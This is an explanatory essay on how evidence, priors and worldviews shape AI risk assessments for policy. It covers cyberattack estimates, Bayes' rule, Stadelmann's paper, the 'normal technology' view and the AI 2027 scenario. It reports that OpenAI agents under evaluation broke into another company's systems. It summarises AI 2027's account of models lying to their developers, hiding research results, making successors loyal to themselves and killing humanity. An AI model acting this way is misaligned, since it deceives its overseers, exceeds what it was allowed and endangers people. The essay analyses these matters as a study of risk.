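# Evidence, worldviews and motivated reasoning in AI risk assessment for public policy

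## What is an AI risk assessment, and what do analysts bring to it?

An AI risk assessment is a judgement of what harm artificial intelligence could cause, how likely and how severe that harm would be, and what would reduce it. Some assessments cover one product in one setting, such as a program that sorts benefit claims. Others cover general-purpose AI as a whole, meaning models such as those behind ChatGPT, which write text and code and can, when set up as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments commission assessments because they have to make decisions about AI before anyone has seen its full effects. Analysts who have read the same studies still give estimates of some risks that differ by a factor of a hundred.

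Three kinds of public decision depend on these judgements, and each requires a somewhat different assessment. A legislature considering AI regulation needs an estimate of the total harm across the country and of the share that a given rule would prevent. A body that funds research or defences needs to know what another million in funding would achieve. A department that wants to procure an AI system needs to know only how risky that system would be in its own office, compared with the staff or software it would replace. An assessment written for one of these purposes can badly mislead people who use it for another.

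Suppose a minister asks an analyst how much AI will increase the harm from cyberattacks over the next five years. The request is realistic, because *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, projects the threat to 2028.

### The parts of the answer

The analyst starts with the hazard, the thing that could go wrong. Intruders may steal data, lock a hospital's files until it pays a ransom, or shut down part of a power grid, and AI can help them find flaws in software, write malicious code and deceive staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing for US policymakers, splits such risks into threat (who would act, and why), vulnerability (where systems could fail) and consequence (what happens if they do). This helps because AI may affect one part much more than another. For instance,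 the NCSC judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase the speed and scale at which they work.

Likelihood and severity both need units. "An attack is likely" means little without a time period and a definition of an attack. Severity might be measured in money lost, operations cancelled or deaths, and adding these together takes a value judgement that no dataset contains. The analyst then estimates how much harm would be prevented by countermeasures, such as faster repair of software flaws or limits on who may use the strongest models. Because the minister asked how far AI will *raise* the harm, the analyst must also estimate the harm that would have occurred without AI, which nobody will ever observe.

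A simple sum brings the parts together:

annual harm = attempted attacks × share that succeed × average loss per success

In an invented example, a country loses $1 billion a year to cyberattacks and would go on losing that much without AI. AI triples the number of attempts, and the loss per successful attack stays the same. Annual harm rises to $1.5 billion if defenders use AI well enough to halve the share of attacks that succeed, and to $4.5 billion if that share goes up by half instead. The harm that AI adds is therefore either $0.5 billion or $3.5 billion, a sevenfold difference that comes entirely from one assumption about defenders.

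*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) uses cyberattacks to illustrate the difference between risk and uncertainty. Analysts generally assess a risk by its likelihood and severity, and uncertainty arises when they cannot estimate one or both reliably. They may know that AI helps with certain hacking tasks but still be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks will become. An honest analyst would therefore give the minister a range and state the assumptions behind it. The minister then has to decide whether to act on that range or wait for a better one, a choice policy writers call the evidence dilemma.

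### Kinds of evidence

The great strength of recorded incidents as evidence is that they happened outside a laboratory. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, so such an event is no longer hypothetical. But incidents are rarely enough to establish cause or frequency. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported on 24 November that the NCSC, the UK's cyber agency, had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September, though none of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new. Three weeks earlier Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, had reported that software makers were finding sharply more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two reports are compatible,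 because the number of attacks involving AI can rise while the total barely changes if criminals are using AI for attacks they would otherwise have made by hand. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, add that a rise in recorded attacks may reflect better detection.

Tests of models are repeatable, and testers can run them before a model reaches the public. The British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a "cyber range", a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. This range had stronger security controls than the institute's earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. The weakness of such tests is that they differ from real-world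 conditions. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do but gives little evidence of what a criminal could get from the public versions. Test results also become outdated quickly. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, wrote that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. Within a year, the two models did so on the simulated network.

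A controlled trial comes closest to isolating AI's own contribution. In an "uplift study", researchers give some people an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well each group does a task. Such trials are expensive and often small, and the models they test are soon out of date. Bengio and colleagues describe uplift studies on biological weapons, in which participants work on harmless stand-in tasks. Early studies found little or no effect, generally without statistical significance. A later one, using a newer model without safeguards, found that AI helped substantially. The early studies had small samples and perhaps unrepresentative participants, so better methods, as well as better models, may explain part of the change. For the ministry's analyst, a trial with novice hackers would show what AI adds in an afternoon or a month, but not how attackers and defenders would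 adapt to each other over five years.

Measured trends show the direction and speed of change, which single tests do not. But a trend may not continue, and the thing measured may be only loosely tied to harm. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story from July, reports that a United Nations panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months. If an analyst extends that trend for five years, complexity grows about 380-fold at seven months per doubling and about 33,000-fold at four months. Both figures rest on the same published range, and neither measures harms such as stolen data or closed hospitals.

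Expert judgement can address questions on which there are no data and combine sources that no formula would combine. The NCSC, for example, draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, and MIT asked 272 experts to rank AI risks by severity. But readers often cannot retrace the experts' reasoning, especially when it relies on classified intelligence. Experts who read the same things may also share the same mistakes.

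Theoretical argument is the only kind of evidence that can reach events with no precedent, but it is only as strong as its weakest premise. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports such an argument from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that attacks will probably grow because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Bengio and colleagues lend the premise some support, since organisations in critical sectors lack standard ways to check the quality of AI security tools and attackers need no such checks. They still regard the balance between attack and defence as uncertain, because a defender can use the same AI to find a flaw and repair it first. The analyst needs the premise to hold until 2031, but Chismon claims only that it holds for now.

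Sorted by the terms of the sum, the analyst's materials look like this:

| Part of the answer | What comes from data | What comes from assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks | AI-assisted attacks have risen since September 2026 | How many of them AI added, and how long the rise will last |
| Share that succeed | The strongest models can break into a secured simulated network | How soon criminals will have such models without safeguards, and how soon defenders will catch up |
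| Loss per success | Losses from past attacks, where victims report them | Whether future attacks will spread further through connected systems |
| Effect of countermeasures | The number of flaws that software makers repair | How quickly organisations will install the repairs, and how attackers will respond |

The minister asked about 2031, but the data cover 2026. Cyberattacks are also one of the better-documented AI risks. The right-hand column would be longer for dangers that may arise from future capabilities, where the evidence, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

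### Worldview, prior, forecast and motivated reasoning

Much of what goes in that column comes from the analyst's worldview, the general beliefs about how technology, institutions and people behave that the analyst held before examining a particular piece of evidence. An analyst who has watched banks withstand one wave of online fraud after another will tend to expect defenders to adapt, while one who has spent a career among hospitals running ten-year-old software will tend not to. The Federation of American Scientists describes how three common views of AI lead people to judge the cyber risk differently. People who think AI is mostly hype consider the concern overrated. Those who see AI as a normal technology expect defences to spread over a couple of decades and keep the problem manageable. Those who expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) fear autonomous attacks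 beyond human control in the near future.

A prior is narrower than a worldview. It is the probability a person gives to one claim before considering a new piece of evidence. For example, an analyst might think it 20% likely that AI will at least double the country's annual losses from cyberattacks by 2031. After reading about the rise in AI-assisted attacks, the analyst might raise that to perhaps 30%. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives the size of the change. The 30% is then the prior for the next piece of evidence.

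A forecast is a claim about the future that events can prove right or wrong. A good one has a date, a probability and terms clear enough that two people would agree on whether it came true. The headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) is a forecast that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It has a date but no probability, and people could disagree afterwards about how much AI makes an attack "AI-powered".

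Everyone who estimates anything needs a prior, which is the estimate they start from and revise as they see more evidence. An analyst who claims to have none, and assumes that next year's losses will match this year's, has adopted a strong one without saying so. A bias is a tendency to err in one direction, whether in choosing a starting estimate or in revising it. People sometimes confuse the two by using "prior" as a polite word for prejudice. A prior of 2% or 60% is not in itself a bias, though either could be badly mistaken or a reasonable summary of what its holder had seen up to then.

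Motivated reasoning is a source of bias in which someone searches for, weighs or interprets evidence in a way that favours a conclusion they want to reach. If the analyst's unit will receive a larger budget when the threat looks grave, she might accept every count of AI-assisted attacks at face value and never ask whether detection improved. A colleague whose job is to attract AI companies to the country might dismiss the same counts and demand a controlled trial. Neither is necessarily lying, or even aware of the bias. The sign of motivated reasoning is an uneven standard, so a reviewer can ask whether each of them would have judged evidence of this quality the same way if it had pointed to the opposite conclusion. An interest in the answer is a reason to ask this question, but it doesn't prove that the reasoning was biased, and a conclusion that someone wanted to reach may still be true.

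### Who assesses AI risk

National bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute, do much of the testing. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a platform that grades models' performance in selected areas, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Other American work is not public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities under an executive order of June 2026, and objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released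 the text.

Two international bodies review research without making policy recommendations. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, draws on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The other body is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members were appointed by the General Assembly and serve in a personal capacity. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026, and its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027. Its first brief on a single topic dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that the brief separates what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI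 Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) describes a tension in any such body, because governments want science attuned to political realities while scientists need freedom from political influence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected bodies would be.

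The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, monitors AI incidents, collects developers' reports on how they manage risk, and has drawn up scenarios of AI progress to 2030. Universities and think tanks, including MIT and the Federation of American Scientists, supply databases and frameworks.

The companies that build AI also assess it. They have better access to their own models than any outsider has, and a financial stake in the result. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that year, its tests had not definitively shown that the model crossed the company's danger threshold for help with weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that further testing would show this, so it applied the stricter safeguards.

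## How does a worldview enter an assessment meant to rest on evidence?

An analyst can cite sources throughout an assessment and still let general beliefs decide its conclusions. In 2025, Thilo Stadelmann, a professor of artificial intelligence at Zurich University of Applied Sciences, tried to avoid this in *Evidence-based AI risk assessment for public policy*, a short debate article for *Public Money & Management*. He complains that almost everyone who speaks about AI's risks argues from what they hope or fear AI will be. He rates ten risks for officials who regulate, fund or buy AI, and ends by advising them to ignore the hypothetical ones.

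Stadelmann cannot fully document ten risks in a few pages, and he often marks a judgement as his own with "I assume" or "I suggest". He also says that he starts by treating AI as a normal technology, a phrase he takes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and thinks others should do the same unless there is evidence to the contrary. Officials can therefore tell which worldview he holds, but it is harder for them to tell how much each verdict depends on it.

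### Four verdicts and their support

Stadelmann argues that alleged threats to human survival all assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) or superintelligence is imminent, and that no plausible scientific path leads to either. Stadelmann therefore considers the threats purely hypothetical, and holds that hypothetical threats must not drive policy.

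Stadelmann's argument depends mostly on the second step, which he supports with three works he has already cited: Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and two technical papers from 2025. Kambhampati and colleagues argue against treating the text a model writes before its answer as thinking, and Kumar and colleagues examine how well neural networks organise what they learn. Both technical papers concern the inner workings of existing kinds of model. Flaws in those workings are a reason to doubt that further development of the same kinds of model will produce superintelligence, but they can't rule out every other route. Stadelmann himself wants governments to fund AI with more common sense, which he expects to come from approaches other than ever larger language models.

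The other steps have gaps too. A person could fear a pandemic that terrorists engineer with AI's help without believing in superintelligence. And the last step is a rule about policy, which no observation of AI could establish. If, to take invented figures, an official is 95% sure that no path to superintelligence will open in the next twenty years, and thinks the chance of existential catastrophe is 10% if one does, the risk is 0.05 × 0.10, or one in 200. Few governments would ignore that. To bring it down to one in 100,000, the official would have to be 99.99% sure that no path will open. Stadelmann doesn't state how sure he is. He says that monitoring the evidence can deal with longer-term risks, but funding the monitoring and choosing what to look for are already policy decisions.

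He concludes that job displacement will have a manageable effect on society, though individuals will feel the changes. He cites Narayanan and Kapoor for the claim that many forecasts of job loss assume general AI, and a *Fortune* article about the payments company Klarna, which had resumed hiring people after an "AI-first" period. He cites no employment data. His main premise is that AI automates tasks rather than jobs and cannot come close to automating the "glue" between tasks. The distinction between tasks and jobs is sensible, but the claim about glue describes what AI could do in 2025, and such claims quickly become outdated.

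Stadelmann gives no source for his verdict on security threats. He sees an arms race between criminals and law enforcement that "currently seems reasonably balanced", and asks governments to help their security services keep pace. This is the easiest of the four verdicts to check because it concerns the present.

On misinformation, again without a source, he makes the pessimistic assumption that people can no longer reliably identify AI-generated content. He is more optimistic about how they will respond, supposing that they dislike being fooled and will shift their trust to smaller, more local and more personal relationships. He therefore rates misinformation a lesser public concern, criminal offences aside. He could have cited a December 2024 essay, listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's index *At a glance*, in which they looked at 78 election deepfakes and concluded that political misinformation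 is not an AI problem. Even that would not support his premise about trust. Someone with a lower opinion of human nature could start from the same technical assumption and predict that voters will stop believing true reports as well.

Stadelmann demands evidence before officials may worry about extinction, yet reassures them about misinformation by offering his own expectation. Worldviews commonly enter assessments this way. A claim that fits the assessor's worldview feels like background knowledge that needs no citation, while one that conflicts with it seems speculative until someone proves it. This doesn't make the four verdicts wrong, since a view's origin can't refute it, but an official should treat them as conditional on the worldview that Stadelmann borrowed.

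### The normal technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the worldview that AI is a normal technology in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They use the term to describe AI today, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it.

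Their argument follows a long causal chain. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it, people and firms decide whether to use them, and over many years workplaces, habits and laws adapt. Each stage limits how fast the technology can spread. Electricity hardly showed in productivity figures for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their factories around production lines. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice, partly because it had learned from a telltale sign, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Even where the stakes are low, people can adopt a technology but use it little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults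 used generative AI, but this came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) draw from the chain their central claim that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI rather than when companies develop it. Institutions therefore have many chances to intervene, and the speed at which capabilities grow matters less than it seems.

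The two accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they dispute that greater capability will lead to power. They argue that an AI that took orders absurdly literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. Engineers can also restrict its permissions, monitor it and build in automatic cut-offs. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, because AI should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own.

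The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls "catastrophic misalignment", in which an advanced AI does disastrous harm by acting against its makers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. It defines a risk as speculative if we do not know whether the true risk is zero and further research could tell us. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and more measurements resolved the question.

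Their policy is resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They recommend early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection, more research on risks, and help for defenders to adopt AI. They oppose "nonproliferation", or keeping powerful AI in few hands, because it would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed when the restrictions failed. They concede that releasing models openly, which they support, could make a superintelligence harder to control if they are wrong.

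Stadelmann uses this view's name but adopts only part of its argument. He dismisses existential risk because he thinks the technology cannot become capable enough to pose it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly, and they say that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make readers doubt their thesis. Stadelmann advises officials to ignore hypothetical risks, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund efforts to find out whether speculative risks are real. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal commentary, predicted that such a catchy phrase would be open to misinterpretation but expected the results to be constructive.

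A theory that no breakthrough can contradict is also hard to test. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is logically sound, because a technology could spread as slowly as electricity did without resembling it in other ways. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor do name one development that would make them more likely to be wrong: recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which in turn designs better AI.

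### The view behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published two weeks before the normal technology essay, starts from recursive self-improvement. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He and his colleagues think it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, and they tell the story month by month through an invented company called OpenBrain.

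The first premise is that AI will automate AI research. OpenBrain builds a "superhuman coder", which Eli Lifland, another of the authors, described to Lawfare as a system as good as the best human programmer but much faster and cheaper. Lifland presented it as a hypothesis that such a system would make research considerably more productive. Better research then yields a better AI researcher, and so on. The AI Futures Project puts a multiplier on each stage, and dividing a year by it gives the time in which the company would make a year's progress at the old pace:

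| Stage in the scenario | Research speed | Time for a year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 times | 3 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 15 days |
| Superhuman remote worker | 100 times | 3.7 days |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 1.5 days |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times | 4.4 hours |

In AI 2027, AI goes from expert level to superintelligence in less than a year. The multipliers are forecasts by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, since nobody could have measured them. The premise that AI can speed up its own development also explains why slow diffusion reassures them so little. The first user of the new AI is the company that built it, so AI can keep improving AI for months before any hospital or factory changes how it works. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on an AI's power lie outside it, and that it cannot remove them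 by improving its own design.

The second premise is that developers train a model by rewarding behaviour they can see, so they know less about the goals they have instilled as its work becomes harder to supervise. In the AI Futures Project's summary, early models sometimes lie to people but do not scheme for power. Later models acquire long-term goals that nobody intended, start making their successors loyal to themselves, and lie about the results of research that might expose them.

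OpenBrain's leaders discover that their AI has been lying and, with China a few months behind, must choose whether to keep racing or slow down. If they race, the AI persuades people to deploy it everywhere, helps build a robot economy and then kills humanity with a biological weapon. If they slow down, they bring in outside researchers and switch to a design whose reasoning people can read. The resulting AI obeys a small committee of executives and officials, who happen to use their power fairly well. AI 2027 still treats such a concentration of power as a danger in its own right.

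The *AI 2027* team was less certain than the title suggests. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explained that Kokotajlo's median date for the "intelligence explosion" had moved to 2028 by publication, though 2027 was still the single most likely year. The scenario's use of evidence has also been criticized. A forum post called *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports* discusses a study in which an AI system produced research ideas but could not reliably pick out the best ones, and the ideas grew repetitive as it produced more. If *AI 2027* relies on such work to claim that AI can take over research, it is open to the same criticism as Stadelmann, that the conclusion goes further than the source supports.

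The two camps have answered each other. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the normal technology theses, including slow diffusion, the speed limits on progress, and the idea that people can control advanced AI without giving it the right goals.

### The premises against the evidence of 2026

The most dramatic evidence on capability comes from mathematics. In July 2025 the best model scored about 5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test run by the research group Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (Radar Digital, December 2026) described how a team of AI agents, guided by a mathematician, settled part of a number theory problem from the 1980s. In software,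 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (METR, November 2026) found that public models complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

This evidence weakens Stadelmann's premise but does not refute it. Someone who saw no scientific path to general AI in 2025 would hardly have expected AI to succeed at research mathematics within eighteen months. His remark about glue no longer holds up well for software, where a day-long task consists largely of deciding what to do next. But in mathematics and software, a computer can test the result by checking the proof or running the program. That is harder for much of the glue in office work, which consists of knowing whom to ask and what the director really meant.

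The same results barely count against the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected capabilities to rise and regard tests as poor guides to practical usefulness. They did predict that AI would far outperform people, as it does in chess, at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, and mathematics may turn out to be one of them.

For *AI 2027*, the relevant capability is research on AI itself. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, objects that most evaluations use narrow tasks with checkable answers, whereas researchers must often backtrack or try an unconventional approach without knowing whether it will succeed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to test open-ended research by giving AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and having the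 papers' own authors grade the work. The agents could do the engineering but struggled with critical parts of the research. This counts against the view that full automation had arrived by July 2026. However, the test is small, and Narayanan and Kapoor are both among its authors, so it would persuade more people if people who disagree with them had helped to design it.

Evidence about goals is harder to interpret. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in the summer of 2026 shows that AI can do harm its developer did not intend, but not that the agents had a secret plan, because an agent pursuing an assigned task too single-mindedly might do the same. The episode also challenges the claim that harm arises at deployment, since OpenAI was still evaluating the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an agent able to reach another company's systems is already deployed in every sense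 that matters. But deployment would then begin inside the laboratory, and the long chain that was supposed to give institutions time would be much shorter.

The labour market looks closer to what the normal technology view predicts, though not uniformly. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026), however, reported that Statistics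 Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

Stadelmann's forecast that the overall effect would be manageable, with painful shifts for individuals, fits these findings fairly well, though he cited none of the data that could have supported it in 2025. The studies differ mainly on cause. A gap between exposed and unexposed jobs suggests that AI plays a part, but a downturn that hits office work harder than nursing would open a similar gap. These comparisons also cannot show whether firms have stopped hiring juniors because AI does the work or because managers expect it soon will.

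Security has to be judged separately from jobs, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their case on jobs but rejected their case on danger in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). They answer that the two cases always had different premises. Slow diffusion protects jobs because firms take years to reorganise, but a criminal does not have to reorganise anything. The risk of misuse depends instead on the balance between attack and defence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to do well in the long run, as they did when automated tools for finding software flaws became freely available. They also expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. The view that AI is a normal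 technology is therefore not enough to show that security is "reasonably balanced".

A case in autumn 2026 tested that balance. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported the hurried repair on 21 October. Word of the flaws had leaked early, but five days later attackers had succeeded only against a researcher's decoy servers, according to *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, October 2026). Defenders had found the flaws first, and most sites got through the first days. A hospital without staff to install the repair would have been more exposed, and Britain's cyber agency was recording a marked rise in AI-driven attacks in the same months. The description "reasonably balanced"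 therefore remains defensible for well-run organisations but is doubtful for others.

No finding from 2026 settles the main dispute. When the *AI 2027* team asked Narayanan and Kapoor what that year would look like, they answered that it would look much like 2025. But in the scenario, the intelligence explosion happens inside one company, with the public months behind, so both camps would expect ordinary employment and economic growth shortly beforehand. Mathematical proofs do not show whether a system that can run a whole research programme would gain power outside the laboratory, or whether its developers would notice if it had acquired goals of its own.

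### Which risks reach the list

A worldview can shape an assessment through the choice of risks to assess, before anyone weighs the studies. Stadelmann took his ten risks from a "top 10" in *AI Magazine*, which he writes that he chose only because it was typical. An editor's view of what belongs in such a list therefore determined which risks his advice to governments covered.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) measured which AI harms the press covers. They collected 31,252 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Using a language model, they picked out 12,385 that described harm and sorted the harms into seven categories. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but only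 25.1% of the Israeli ones. In every country, the press wrote least about the category that includes over-reliance on AI and loss of human autonomy, which appeared in 9.3% of articles overall. Stadelmann calls this danger dependence and ranks it among the most serious, so his priorities differ from the media's on this point.

American outlets' coverage also varied with their politics. Those on the right mentioned malicious use in 43.1% of their articles and those on the left in 36.2%, but they often differed over who would misuse AI. Outlets on the right warned of officials who would make AI "woke", and outlets on the left warned of extremists who would spread conspiracy theories. When they covered failures of AI systems, outlets on the left tended to write about unreliable products and those on the right about human extinction. The sample is also biased, because the researchers could retrieve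 only 17.5% of the articles they had located and lost those behind paywalls. What newspapers print also may not match what officials read or believe.

News can still enter an assessment through datasets built from press reports. The AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, draws on such reports, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns that it therefore reflects journalists' choices about what to cover. If an analyst counts its entries to see which harms are common, the result will partly reflect what editors found interesting.

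The method of calculation can also affect which risks get priority. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argue that people who multiply small probabilities by enormous numbers of future lives will always rank extinction above present injustice. They suspect that such analysts also favour dangers with short causal chains, which are easy to model. Analysts would then give less attention to a slower route to disaster that is harder to put into a formula, in which human rights violations lead to the decay of democracy and then to governments that can no longer cooperate. Müller and Spielkamp concede that it would take empirical research to establish how common this bias is. AlgorithmWatch itself works on accountability for present harms, and the argument would direct attention towards that work.

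Among policy writers, the selection may take the form of a story. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to destroy humanity, wants an international "off switch" for its development. The investor Marc Andreessen sees technology as the source of everything good and regulation as the enemy. The Distributed AI Research Institute starts from existing inequality and wants affected communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. Each story makes one kind of remedy look necessary and the others irrelevant. Oldenburg and Papyshev find similar assumptions in law, such as the 2023 American executive order, which used the amount of computing power behind a model as a sign of danger and so gave less weight to how people would use it.

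The comparison uses one text for each of the three camps, so it illustrates their stories but does not show how widely people hold them. It also leaves out the normal technology view. Oldenburg and Papyshev do not know how such ideas reach the people who draft laws, whether through lobbying, the press or some other channel, and they suggest that researchers interview those involved to find out.

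## How can analysts with the same evidence reach different forecasts?

Analysts who agree on which risk to assess, and who accept the same findings about it, can still give very different forecasts because they start from different priors. Bayes' rule describes how a prior and new evidence combine. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 25% equals odds of 1 to 3, and a probability of 0.1% equals odds of 1 to 999. The rule is:

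posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the analyst's odds after considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 should make the analyst more confident in the claim, a ratio below 1 should make them less confident, and a ratio of 1 should change nothing.

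Suppose a sceptical analyst and a worried one consider the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The sceptic starts at 0.1% and the worried analyst at 25%, figures close to those that real sceptics and concerned experts have given. Researchers then publish a finding that both analysts consider ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The sceptic's odds rise from 1/999 to 10/999, a probability of about 1%. The worried analyst's odds rise from 1/3 to 10/3, a probability of about 77%. The gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to 76, though both applied Bayes' rule correctly and neither disputed the finding. Raising the sceptic to 25%, where the worried analyst began, would take evidence about 333 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false.

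Further evidence of the same strength closes the gap eventually, but only after widening it again:

| Findings so far, each with a ratio of 10 | Sceptic | Worried analyst | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 25% | 25 |
| 1 | 1% | 77% | 76 |
| 2 | 9% | 97% | 88 |
| 3 | 50% | 99.7% | 50 |
| 4 | 91% | 99.97% | 9 |

The findings must also be independent. Five newspaper articles about one break-in are a single piece of evidence, and an analyst who multiplies by ten for each article wrongly counts it five times.

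Little of the evidence about AI is this strong. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of AI companies' growing revenue, which is consistent with an investment bubble or with useful but narrow products that will not soon lead to general AI. If revenue would have grown about as fast under every explanation, the growth has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Analysts may also disagree about the ratio. The worried analyst may think the Hugging Face break-in five times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe, while the sceptic may think careless engineers would sooner or later have caused such an accident in any world.

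### Where a prior comes from

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to someone who doubts it, and argue that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

Induction estimates how likely an event is from how often similar events have happened. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. The insurer has to choose that class, but the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice is harder for political events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock observed that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI is even less like any past event. Forecasters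 have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

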